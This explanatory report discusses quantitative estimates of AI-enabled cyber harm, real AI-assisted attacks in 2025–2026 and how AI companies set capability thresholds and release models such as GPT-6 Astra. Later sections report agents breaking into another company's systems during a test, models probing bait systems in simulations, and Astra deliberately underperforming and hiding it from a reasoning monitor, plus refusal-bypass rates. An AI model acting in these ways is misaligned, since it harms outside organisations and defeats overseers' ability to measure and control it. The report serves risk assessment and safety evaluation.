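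The scenario rankings are weaker evidence. Phishing ranks first based only on estimates from simulated experts, who worked from benchmarks that don't test persuasion. Since human and simulated experts can differ by a factor of ten on the one scenario they share, a human panel might well rank the other eight differently. Even within the shared scenario, the two groups disagree about which step contributes most to the improvement in the attack's odds with 2025 AI. Privilege Escalation accounts for most of the improvement in the humans' estimates, while Execution accounts for the largest share in the simulated experts' most likely values.

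Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Using them to choose what to investigate next is reasonable, but a security team that moved its budget from one step to another because of these rankings would be relying on them too much. The direction of change within a single scenario is better supported, when the same experts compare much weaker AI with much stronger AI.

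### Rare disasters

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous losses make up much of the total. In the records analysed in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 85% of incidents cost less than $2m, while 0.17%, or about one in 600, cost more than $1bn. The billion-dollar incidents add at least $1.7m to the average loss (0.17% × $1bn), which is at least as much as all the incidents below $2m add together (at most 85% × $2m = $1.7m).

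A random sample of 100 of these incidents would have an 84% chance of including none that cost more than $1bn, and its average cost would probably be much too low.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds loss tails so heavy that the fitted distributions have no finite average. Real losses can't be infinite, but the average of past losses is a poor guide to future losses because one new disaster can exceed everything recorded before. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) finds heavy tails but a finite average in complaints to France's Gendarmerie, a national police force. Whether the average is finite may depend on which attacks and victims a dataset covers.

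A common way to describe a heavy tail is a power law:

P(loss greater than x) is proportional to 1 ÷ x^α

The smaller α is, the more common very large losses are, and at 1 or below the average loss is infinite unless something limits the largest loss. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found an α of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per incident. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied economic losses, using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years. It found that events ten times as large are five to seven times as rare, which gives an α of 0.70 to 0.85. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds 1.4 to 2 times as much to the expected loss as the step below it, so most of the expected loss comes from the largest possible events.

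Extrapolating from smaller events, Henderson and colleagues expect an event costing $100bn to $250bn about once in 206 years. That averages $0.5bn to $1.2bn a year, several times the $102m baseline for small-firm ransomware. But a ten-year record would have a 95% chance of containing no such event. The estimate is also uncertain because it assumes the same pattern holds for events 100 times as large as any in 2020–2024.

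Experts who think mainly about typical attacks might underestimate average harm because they overlook rare, very costly ones. This matters less for a single attack on a small firm, because a company with at most $50m in revenue is unlikely to lose $1bn. It matters more for attacks on electricity companies. Suppose such an attack costs $1bn in 99 cases out of 100 and $200bn in the other one. The average is about $3bn, so an expert who answered $1bn would leave out two-thirds of the expected harm.

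Murray and colleagues recommend separate models for such losses. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. A government deciding how large a disaster to prepare for learns more from being told that it has a 1% chance each year of losing $100bn than from being told that the average loss is $1bn a year.

### Why the nine totals don't add up to global risk

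Each scenario covers only a narrow part of cybercrime. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars for the cost of all cybercrime, and the $102m for small-firm ransomware is at most about a thousandth of that.

Summing the scenarios' estimates could also count some harm twice. In the scenario about hackers who steal passwords to sell, much of the harm comes later, when somebody uses the passwords in a ransomware attack. Murray and colleagues estimate this later harm only roughly and suggest linking the models in future. Anyone who added a scenario for ransomware attacks that begin with stolen passwords would have to avoid counting the same attacks in both.

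An average of the nine ratios wouldn't give the global increase either. If AI doubled a type of crime that causes 1% of losses and left the rest unchanged, total losses would rise by 1%. A global estimate needs a weight for each type of attack and some allowance for types that no scenario covers.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

In the comments under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic whom SaferAI's team addresses as Fabien proposes a simpler method, which is to give cybersecurity experts a full description of what a new model can do and ask them to estimate the yearly damage. Fabien doubts that benchmark scores are very informative about the likely impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, and expects the direct estimate to be more accurate than one built from experts' answers to narrow questions, even if those experts get the same description.

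The main objection to multiplying the parts of a model together is that this leaves out feedback. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people may try it. If losses become very large, companies will spend more on defence, governments may step in, and attackers will run out of easy targets. Fabien argues that a model without these effects can be badly wrong even if experts estimate each part carefully, whereas experts who estimate the total directly can take the effects into account.

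SaferAI's team replies that narrow questions are easier to answer and that some research supports using them. A standard textbook cites three studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. The team concedes that these studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and that errors in combining the parts could cancel out the benefit. If an expert overestimates each of nine step probabilities by 10%, multiplying them makes the chain probability 2.4 times too high.

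The team had also argued that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien considers this a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model chosen by the organisers would hide that disagreement. The team still worries that experts asked for a total would picture different attacks. It admits that averaging over those differences might be an advantage, and that it hasn't tested this.

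Experts have also estimated biological risks directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

Fabien is right that feedback could change the answer a lot, and SaferAI's team agrees that the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they are static. But asking experts for a total doesn't ensure that they consider feedback or judge it well. The detailed method at least shows where an estimate came from, so someone else can correct it.

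The team would like to use both methods and calibrate the detailed one against the direct one, but says it lacks the time and the money to pay experts. Its one scenario with human experts cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. A first test could be much cheaper. After giving their 50 estimates, the same experts could estimate total yearly harm directly and then see the result of multiplying their earlier estimates. If the two numbers were far apart, each expert could explain which factor was wrong or what the model had left out.

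## Do the estimates fit the attacks seen in 2025 and 2026?

The estimates fit the attacks only partly. Reported attacks rose sharply in 2026, and attackers used AI agents to run some of them, roughly in line with SaferAI's estimates, but ransom payments have not risen to match. It is still unknown whether AI has made attempts more likely to succeed, because nobody publishes a count of failed attempts.

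### What a fair test needs

Murray and colleagues ask readers not to treat their results as a forecast of real risk. The estimates assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of AI at a given benchmark level. In 2025 no AI could solve all the tasks behind the "saturated" estimates, so nobody could check those estimates. Once attackers have such AI, attack data can be evidence for or against them.

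If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, any attacker could download the equivalent of the best AI of October 2025 by about May 2026. An open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026 and saturated Cybench, would have followed between August and November. Ransomware figures for July to September 2026 therefore mainly test the estimates for 2025 AI. The autumn's reports are the first that could help test the estimates for saturated benchmarks, and only for Cybench, since BountyBench has no current results.

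The totals are too uncertain to test. With 2025 AI, SaferAI's estimate for ransomware against small firms ranges from $8.8m to $1.75bn a year, so almost any outcome would fit. A more useful test is whether each factor has moved in the expected direction.

| Factor | Expected change as AI improves | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More gangs, including newcomers | New groups, people running attack tools |
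| Attempts per actor | Somewhat more | All attacks, including failures |
| Chance of success | Better odds at several steps | Successes as a share of attempts |
| Damage per success | Slightly larger losses | Ransoms paid, recovery costs |

Most public statistics count successful attacks, which combine the first three factors. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values for those three factors gives about twice as many successful attacks on small firms with 2025 AI, and 4.6 times as many at saturation.

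### Attacks that AI largely ran

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted what it called the first documented espionage campaign run largely by AI. According to Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking*, it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to find vulnerabilities and collect passwords. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

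This is mainly evidence about the number of attempts. If the hackers' time were their only limit, handing 80–90% of the work to Claude would let them take on five to ten times as many targets. The simulated experts expected a ransomware gang with 2025 AI to make only about 8% more attempts. The comparison is loose, because Claude may have done work that people would have skipped, and a gang also has to find servers and avoid the police. Still, it suggests that 8% may be much too low.

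Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. The simulated experts predicted that AI would mislead a top state's hackers in this sort of way, so they lowered several factors a little, which together cut the estimated harm from espionage a lot. The group used Claude anyway, presumably because it saved more time than it wasted. One campaign can't show whether espionage as a whole became more damaging.

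A ransomware attack in mid-2026, known as JadePuffer, contained worse errors. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that an AI agent carried out the attack, which the security company Sysdig uncovered. The agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. But it may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it encrypted the victim's data in a way that didn't allow recovery. Paying the ransom would therefore not have restored the data, and the money might not have reached the attacker. SaferAI's model would count such an attack as a success with no ransom and a high recovery cost. A Sysdig specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. If so, AI may bring in newcomers who do a lot of damage but earn very little.

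Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would stay involved. Neither case contradicts this forecast, because people made the main decisions in the espionage campaign and JadePuffer was not very advanced.

### More attacks, and perhaps more attackers

In November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software built for security testing (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers combine this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This supports SaferAI's assumption that safeguards don't keep determined attackers away from capable AI.

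According to the NCSC, the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, but exploit no new kinds of weakness. This suggests many more attempts per attacker, but the number of attempts was never the largest source of change in SaferAI's scenarios. The "marked rise" is also unquantified, and part of it may come from attackers who switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

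The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a December 5 notice, describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. Attackers used AI tools in multiple phases, from reconnaissance to exfiltration. Skinner (2026) writes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), the FBI gives no count of incidents, and people still pick the targets and supervise the tools.

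ThreatRoundup also relays a count of control panels for ARTEX, the open-source tool at the centre of the FBI notice, which is the closest available figure to a count of actors. ARTEX came out in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. The count found 8,427 panels visible on the internet from June to late November, 90% of which first appeared after ARTEX was removed from GitHub. Some panels belong to researchers and security testers, one attacker may run several, and careful attackers would hide theirs, so the count shows how fast the tool spread but not how many new criminals there are.

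Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The daily rate rose from 3.4 to 52, a 15-fold increase. Taken at face value, this is far above even the 4.6-fold increase that the estimates imply at saturation.

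The Japanese figures should not be taken at face value. One attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, which *Double Trouble* says is increasingly common. The figures are preliminary, and the commission had never released such figures before. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that they leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The total of 260 million people affected also counts many people more than once.

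Another count of Japanese incidents grew much more slowly than the commission's. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives 193 incidents in October, up 138% from September. The commission's daily rate rose about fivefold from September to the first half of October.

Attackers may also have switched to Japanese targets from targets elsewhere. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reports that AI has removed the language barrier that used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. AI would then have changed which targets attackers chose, but the world total would have risen by less than Japan's. Between April and September, reports were already arriving at twice the previous year's monthly rate. That matches the doubling implied for 2025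 AI, but probably by chance, since the Japanese figures cover all kinds of breach.

Claimed ransomware attacks also reached a quarterly record of 2,627 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research site Comparitech (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). The security company GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) describes an expanding ransomware ecosystem, which fits the prediction of more gangs.

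Such counts depend heavily on gangs' own claims. Gangs usually publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If the share who pay fell from 50% to 21%, as it did among GuidePoint's clients, there would be 58% more names to publish.

Some attacks also need no hacking skill. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that several ransomware groups are emailing and phoning senior partners at law firms to trick them into giving up data. Coveware expects the campaign to affect most of America's 100 largest law firms. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests this kind of deception, so these victims would add to the ransomware counts but would not support a forecast based on those benchmarks.

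Together, these sources make it very likely that attacks really increased. They don't show how much of the increase is due to AI, or how much came from new attackers rather than existing ones attacking more often.

### Do more attempts succeed?

A thousand attempts with a 6.4% success rate produce 64 victims, and so do 6,400 attempts with a 1% success rate. The NCSC says the tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, which sounds more like the second case. If that is typical, AI could be lowering the average success rate while raising the number of victims. But in SaferAI's estimates for small firms, a higher chance of success accounts for more than half of the added harm with 2025 AI. The NCSC's description is only weak evidence against this, because the NCSC is least likely to see attacks that are quiet and successful.

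*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered software flaws. This suggests that AI had not yet made breaking in (the Initial Access stage) much easier, but the evidence is weak because some exploitation goes unnoticed.

An exact count of exploited flaws wouldn't settle the question. If the number of known flaws doubled and attackers kept exploiting the same share, they would be exploiting twice as many flaws, even though the steady share might look like no change. They might also use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000, so we can't work out the number of attacks, or how often they succeed, from the number of exploited flaws.

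However, exploits have become a more common way to break in. According to a report by the telecoms company Verizon, cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they started 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. AI may have contributed, but the share would also rise if stolen passwords had become less useful. A similar shift among ransomware gangs would raise the number of gangs in SaferAI's scenario from ten to about 15, because the scenario includes only gangs that break in with exploits. The model would count the additional five as new actors, even though they were existing gangs that had changed methods.

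### Ransoms fell short of the estimates

The simulated experts expected 2025 AI to raise the share of victims who pay from 30% to 34% and the average payment from $550,000 to about $627,000. The later figures in the table come from GuidePoint, as cited by Hinton, and from Verizon and Chainalysis, as cited by Trent (2026) in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*.

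| | Data behind the baseline | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who pay | About 30% | 28% in 2025 (Chainalysis); at most 31% (Verizon, 2026); 21% in the third quarter of 2026 (GuidePoint) |
| Average payment | $550,000 | $321,000 in the third quarter of 2026 (GuidePoint) |
| Ransoms worldwide | $813m in 2024 | About $820m in 2025 (Chainalysis) |

GuidePoint's figures are the only ones here from a period when most gangs could have had the equivalent of the best 2025 AI. They cover just 29 negotiations, in which about six clients paid. A year earlier, half of 18 clients paid, an average of $240,000 each. So although the average payment rose, the expected ransom per case fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. GuidePoint says its cases tend to be severe and many of its clients have insurance, so they may not resemble the small firms in SaferAI's scenario. If they do, replacing the baseline's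 $165,000 with $66,000 would lower the damage per successful attack by 12%.

Trent describes the 2025 worldwide total of $820m as an 8% fall, although it looks flat against the 2024 figure SaferAI used. Chainalysis must therefore have since raised its 2024 figure to about $890m. If the 2025 figure later rises by the same proportion, the fall will disappear. Claimed attacks rose by about 50% in 2025, so the average ransom per claimed attack fell by a third or more, whether total payments fell or stayed flat. This shows that attacks can become much more common without bringing in more money, but it doesn't refute SaferAI's estimates, because most of 2025 came before the AI they cover.

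Victims seem to have learned that paying to keep stolen data secret isn't worth much. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the Cl0p gang through five campaigns in which it exploited a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software to steal data from many companies at once. In the first, in 2021, Coveware estimates that about a quarter of more than 100 victims paid, probably earning the gang tens of millions of dollars. Companies then had little confidence that they could work out what had been taken, and many saw payment as a way to make the problem go away. SaferAI's models don't account for victims learning in this way.

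Ransomware gangs are moving towards stealing data without encrypting the victim's files, according to the professional association ISACA. A company that can still use its files probably spends less on recovery, so a record number of victims needn't mean record losses.

Ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled damage. The rest is the cost of recovery, which payment data don't cover. The simulated experts expected 2025 AI to raise this cost by about 8%, and by 17% at saturation. Increases of this size would be hard to detect in surveys, and even a clear change in the next survey would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because average costs already vary far more from year to year. In the Sophos surveys that Murray and colleagues used, the average recovery cost across all firms was $1.82m in 2023, more than $2.7m in 2024 and $1.53m in 2025. Among firms with less than $10m in revenue, it rose from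 about $160,000 to $1.2m in one year.

### Hidden AI and better defences

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. The FBI lists very fast decisions as one sign, and ARTEX's name sometimes appears in the records of an attack. Someone who used AI only to choose a victim or write an email would leave neither clue. Careless attackers with ready-made tools therefore probably make up too large a share of the known cases. People can also suspect an attack where there was none. Skinner reports that after widespread technology outages in the United States in the autumn of 2026, officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults.

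AI companies have a clearer view, but only of their own users. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work in the espionage campaign because the hackers used Anthropic's service. It would not have seen the campaign if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. As attackers move to such models, the companies could report less misuse even while total misuse grows.

Defences are changing as well. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that big technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. If AI doubled attackers' odds of success while better defences halved them, the number of victims would stay the same, even though attackers would still do twice as well with AI as without it. Crime statistics can only compare one year with another, so they can't directly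 measure SaferAI's uplift, which compares the same year with and without AI.

Current tools are noisy, so researchers have a chance to measure the missing success rate. A security company that monitors thousands of similar networks could record each attempt by an AI agent and the last step it completed. Researchers could then calculate the probability that an AI agent completes each step and compare it with the probability for human attackers. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier, so this may not work for long.

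## How do AI companies and regulators act on cyber scores?

AI companies mostly use cyber scores to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a written description of an ability that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Companies don't usually publish estimates of how many attacks a model would add or what those attacks would cost.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares different kinds of limits in its guidance on cyber risk. A limit on risk would be the most direct, but companies would struggle to apply it reliably because future risk is hard to estimate. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to apply, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and most companies use them. The Forum's members are AI companies, so its guidance partly describes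 what they already do.

### Four companies' thresholds

The table gives shortened versions of the definitions that the Forum collected. OpenAI's entries for attackers and harm come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian rules.

| Company | What the model can do | Attacker | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-day exploits | Not specified | Destruction, with no amount given |
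| Google | Give substantial help with high-impact attacks | Not specified | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enable large-scale fraud | No skilled attacker needed for the first two | Widespread economic damage, for fraud |
| OpenAI (High) | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Small organisations | Severe harm, such as over 50 deaths or $1bn in losses from one incident |
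| OpenAI (Critical) | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | No skilled attacker needed | The same |

Google's wording is the closest to SaferAI's yearly harm, because it mentions expected harm, but it doesn't say how much harm is severe.

Most of these definitions concern AI that helps unskilled people or carries out attacks on its own. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company frameworks generally don't discuss how AI might help highly skilled groups, which may be able to do the most harm. It adds that nobody has defined what counts as "significant" help.

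A focus on single large incidents can miss harm that builds up from many small ones. With both benchmarks saturated, the simulated experts' most likely values for small-firm ransomware imply about 590 successful attacks a year at about $0.9m each. The yearly total is more than $500m, but no single attack comes near $1bn. One of the open questions the Forum lists is how to treat help that adds up across many novices, compared with help that lets one attacker cause enormous harm.

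The benchmarks behind these thresholds are quickly becoming outdated. The Forum lists nine that its members have cited, and at least three of them, Cybench, CyberGym Level 1 and CVE-Bench, can no longer distinguish between the best models. The only one it lists for Google DeepMind, SWE-bench Verified, tests general programming rather than hacking.

### From threat model to test

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies build threat models, which describe how someone might use AI to cause harm. A company starts from the worst plausible outcomes, often drawing on past disasters such as NotPetya. It then describes the attackers, the flaws they would exploit, their techniques, the stages of the kill chain and the likely impact. It looks for the steps that hold attackers back and chooses tests for the skills those steps require. It should state its assumptions and update the model as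 attackers change their methods.

Up to this point, the Forum's advice is close to SaferAI's method, but it then recommends weighing all the test results together rather than estimating a probability for each step, as SaferAI does. The Forum says it is still unclear what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, so two companies with the same results could reasonably reach different conclusions.

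### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it started planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk.

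GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Before it had finished testing, it responded to this doubt by tightening security, monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and pausing work that didn't meet the new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

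Several kinds of test informed the first conclusion, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected contamination, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the given flaw but remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
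- **Unknown flaws in real products.** OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and then supervised it without offering ideas. It broke out of a browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account, within 12 hours.
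- **Outside testing.** Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results don't settle whether Astra can exploit "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded against one browser and one operating system in its own expert-led tests, while Irregular found that it could not breach the hardest targets. The two evidently used "hardened" somewhat differently. OpenAI's decision to call the model Critical was therefore a judgement, but a sensible one, since wrongly choosing the lower level could have had much worse consequences.

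The second conclusion, that the safeguards were sufficient, depended even more on judgement, although OpenAI did measure parts of them. In tests designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write demonstration exploits with the standard safeguards, and 92% with the looser settings that OpenAI offers to approved defenders. Four outside firms also looked for ways round the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

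Attackers can try new prompts after a refusal, so a refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much harm is prevented. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also uses classifiers that block dangerous answers, and it can restrict or ban accounts, so the real chance should be lower. How much lower depends on how persistent attackers are, how many accounts they have, and whether a single answer is enough to help them.

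| Link | How OpenAI established it |
|---|---|
| Astra can find and exploit flaws | Measured |
| This ability amounts to Critical | Judged, using the measurements |
| Safeguards block many harmful requests | Measured, on test requests |
| Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Judged |
| Number of attackers, attempts and yearly losses | No published estimate |

OpenAI considered three specific disaster scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at major financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. This resembles Google DeepMind's cost measure, but OpenAI doesn't publish the size of any reduction. The company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and company leaders made the decision,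 using an internal report with details too sensitive to publish.

A model's tier determines its safeguards. OpenAI later released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it classed as High. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, but not the extra ones it had added for Astra.

### Harm without an attacker

OpenAI also has to consider that a model might attack somebody without being asked to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking the ExploitGym test. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the incident, and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

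OpenAI then simulated the test, with other systems nearby as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. SaferAI's formula starts from the number of human attackers, so it doesn't cover this kind of harm. To estimate it, a modeller would need to replace the numbers of attackers and attempts with the number of times people run such agents and the chance that one goes out of bounds.

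### When "it can't do that" stops working

When models were less capable, a company could argue that its model was safe because it couldn't carry out the harmful task. Goemans and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The company identifies a harmful step, finds an easier task that requires the same skill, and shows that the model fails it. For example, a model that can't find a simple flaw in a small program presumably can't find a subtle one in a major browser.

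This argument needs no estimate of attackers or damage, because a model that can't help with a necessary step adds no risk through that step. But it applies only when the model fails the test. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove the model has reached it. Once a model solves the easier task, the developer can no longer use that task to rule out the harder one, and still doesn't know whether the model can do it.

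On August 7, OpenAI acted because it lacked reassurance that Astra was below the Critical level, rather than waiting for proof that Astra had reached it. It had already retired the puzzles it used to assess the High level, because its models solved nearly all of them.

A failed test can also give false reassurance, because the model may succeed with better software around it, as happened on Singer and colleagues' simulated networks. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

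Models may also fail tests on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that if a model did, the company probably couldn't reliably catch it.

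Some inability arguments may still hold for a while. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges in Irregular's test and succeeded at only about half of the evasion tasks. But a model with a 35% chance of solving each Elite challenge would still fail all seven about one time in 20. Inability arguments can also stop holding quickly, as one did when Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to complete.

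When a company can no longer claim that its model lacks an ability, it has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) makes this point about the Zero Energy result, because AISI tested the models without their safeguards. A company can't rely on this argument for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

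### What the rules require

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model how their AI could cause large-scale harm, and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimates can be numerical or qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company can meet this requirement without a calculation like SaferAI's.

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, but it expresses the result as one of three tiers, without a probability or an amount of money. The lowest tier covers help with known methods of attack, and the other two closely match High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high. It also promises to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail.

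The same document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic has made written risk assessments a larger part of its system. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on Risk Reports, including rules for publishing them, redacting them and having outsiders review them. These reports could contain estimates of harm, which outside reviewers could then challenge.

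### Thresholds or estimates?

Murray and colleagues object that a company that hasn't measured the risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or show that the safeguards are sufficient. They also argue that thresholds treat each capability separately, although several moderate capabilities may be more dangerous together than a single outstanding one. In a companion paper, Touzet and colleagues studied how five other safety-critical fields manage risk, and recommended that AI companies model the path from a hazard to harm.

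OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical, so it can saturate in much the same way as a benchmark. In a made-up example, criminals with full access to a model would add $10bn a year to losses, and safeguards would prevent 95% of that. The remaining $500m might be acceptable. If full access to the next model would add $50bn a year, the same safeguards would leave $2.5bn. The two models could both be Critical and have equally effective safeguards, so the threshold would not distinguish between them.

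One reason to use thresholds is that estimates of harm are still too uncertain to regulate by. If a regulator banned AI that added more than $500m a year to small-firm ransomware losses, nobody could say whether the AI of October 2025 complied, because SaferAI's estimate of total losses with that AI ranges from $8.8m to $1.75bn. A company that wanted to release its model could choose favourable assumptions and remain within that range.

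Companies can also act faster on thresholds than on estimates of harm. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days, and it tightened its controls at the start of that period. SaferAI needed eight weeks to get human experts' estimates for a single scenario. It would be a mistake for a company to put off encrypting its model until people agreed on the number of ransomware gangs.

This is a strong argument for using thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, but a much weaker one for using them to decide when the safeguards are enough. Anyone who approves a release has judged the remaining risk, and leaving out the numbers only makes that judgement harder to check. SaferAI's best argument for publishing uncertain estimates is that other experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

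Companies could publish risk estimates and still keep their thresholds. OpenAI already assesses how Astra would change the time, cost and skill needed for its three disaster scenarios. It could publish a range of risk estimates for each scenario, with and without safeguards, while withholding the technical details. The ranges would be wide, but outsiders could see whether the company expects its safeguards to halve the risk or cut it a hundredfold.
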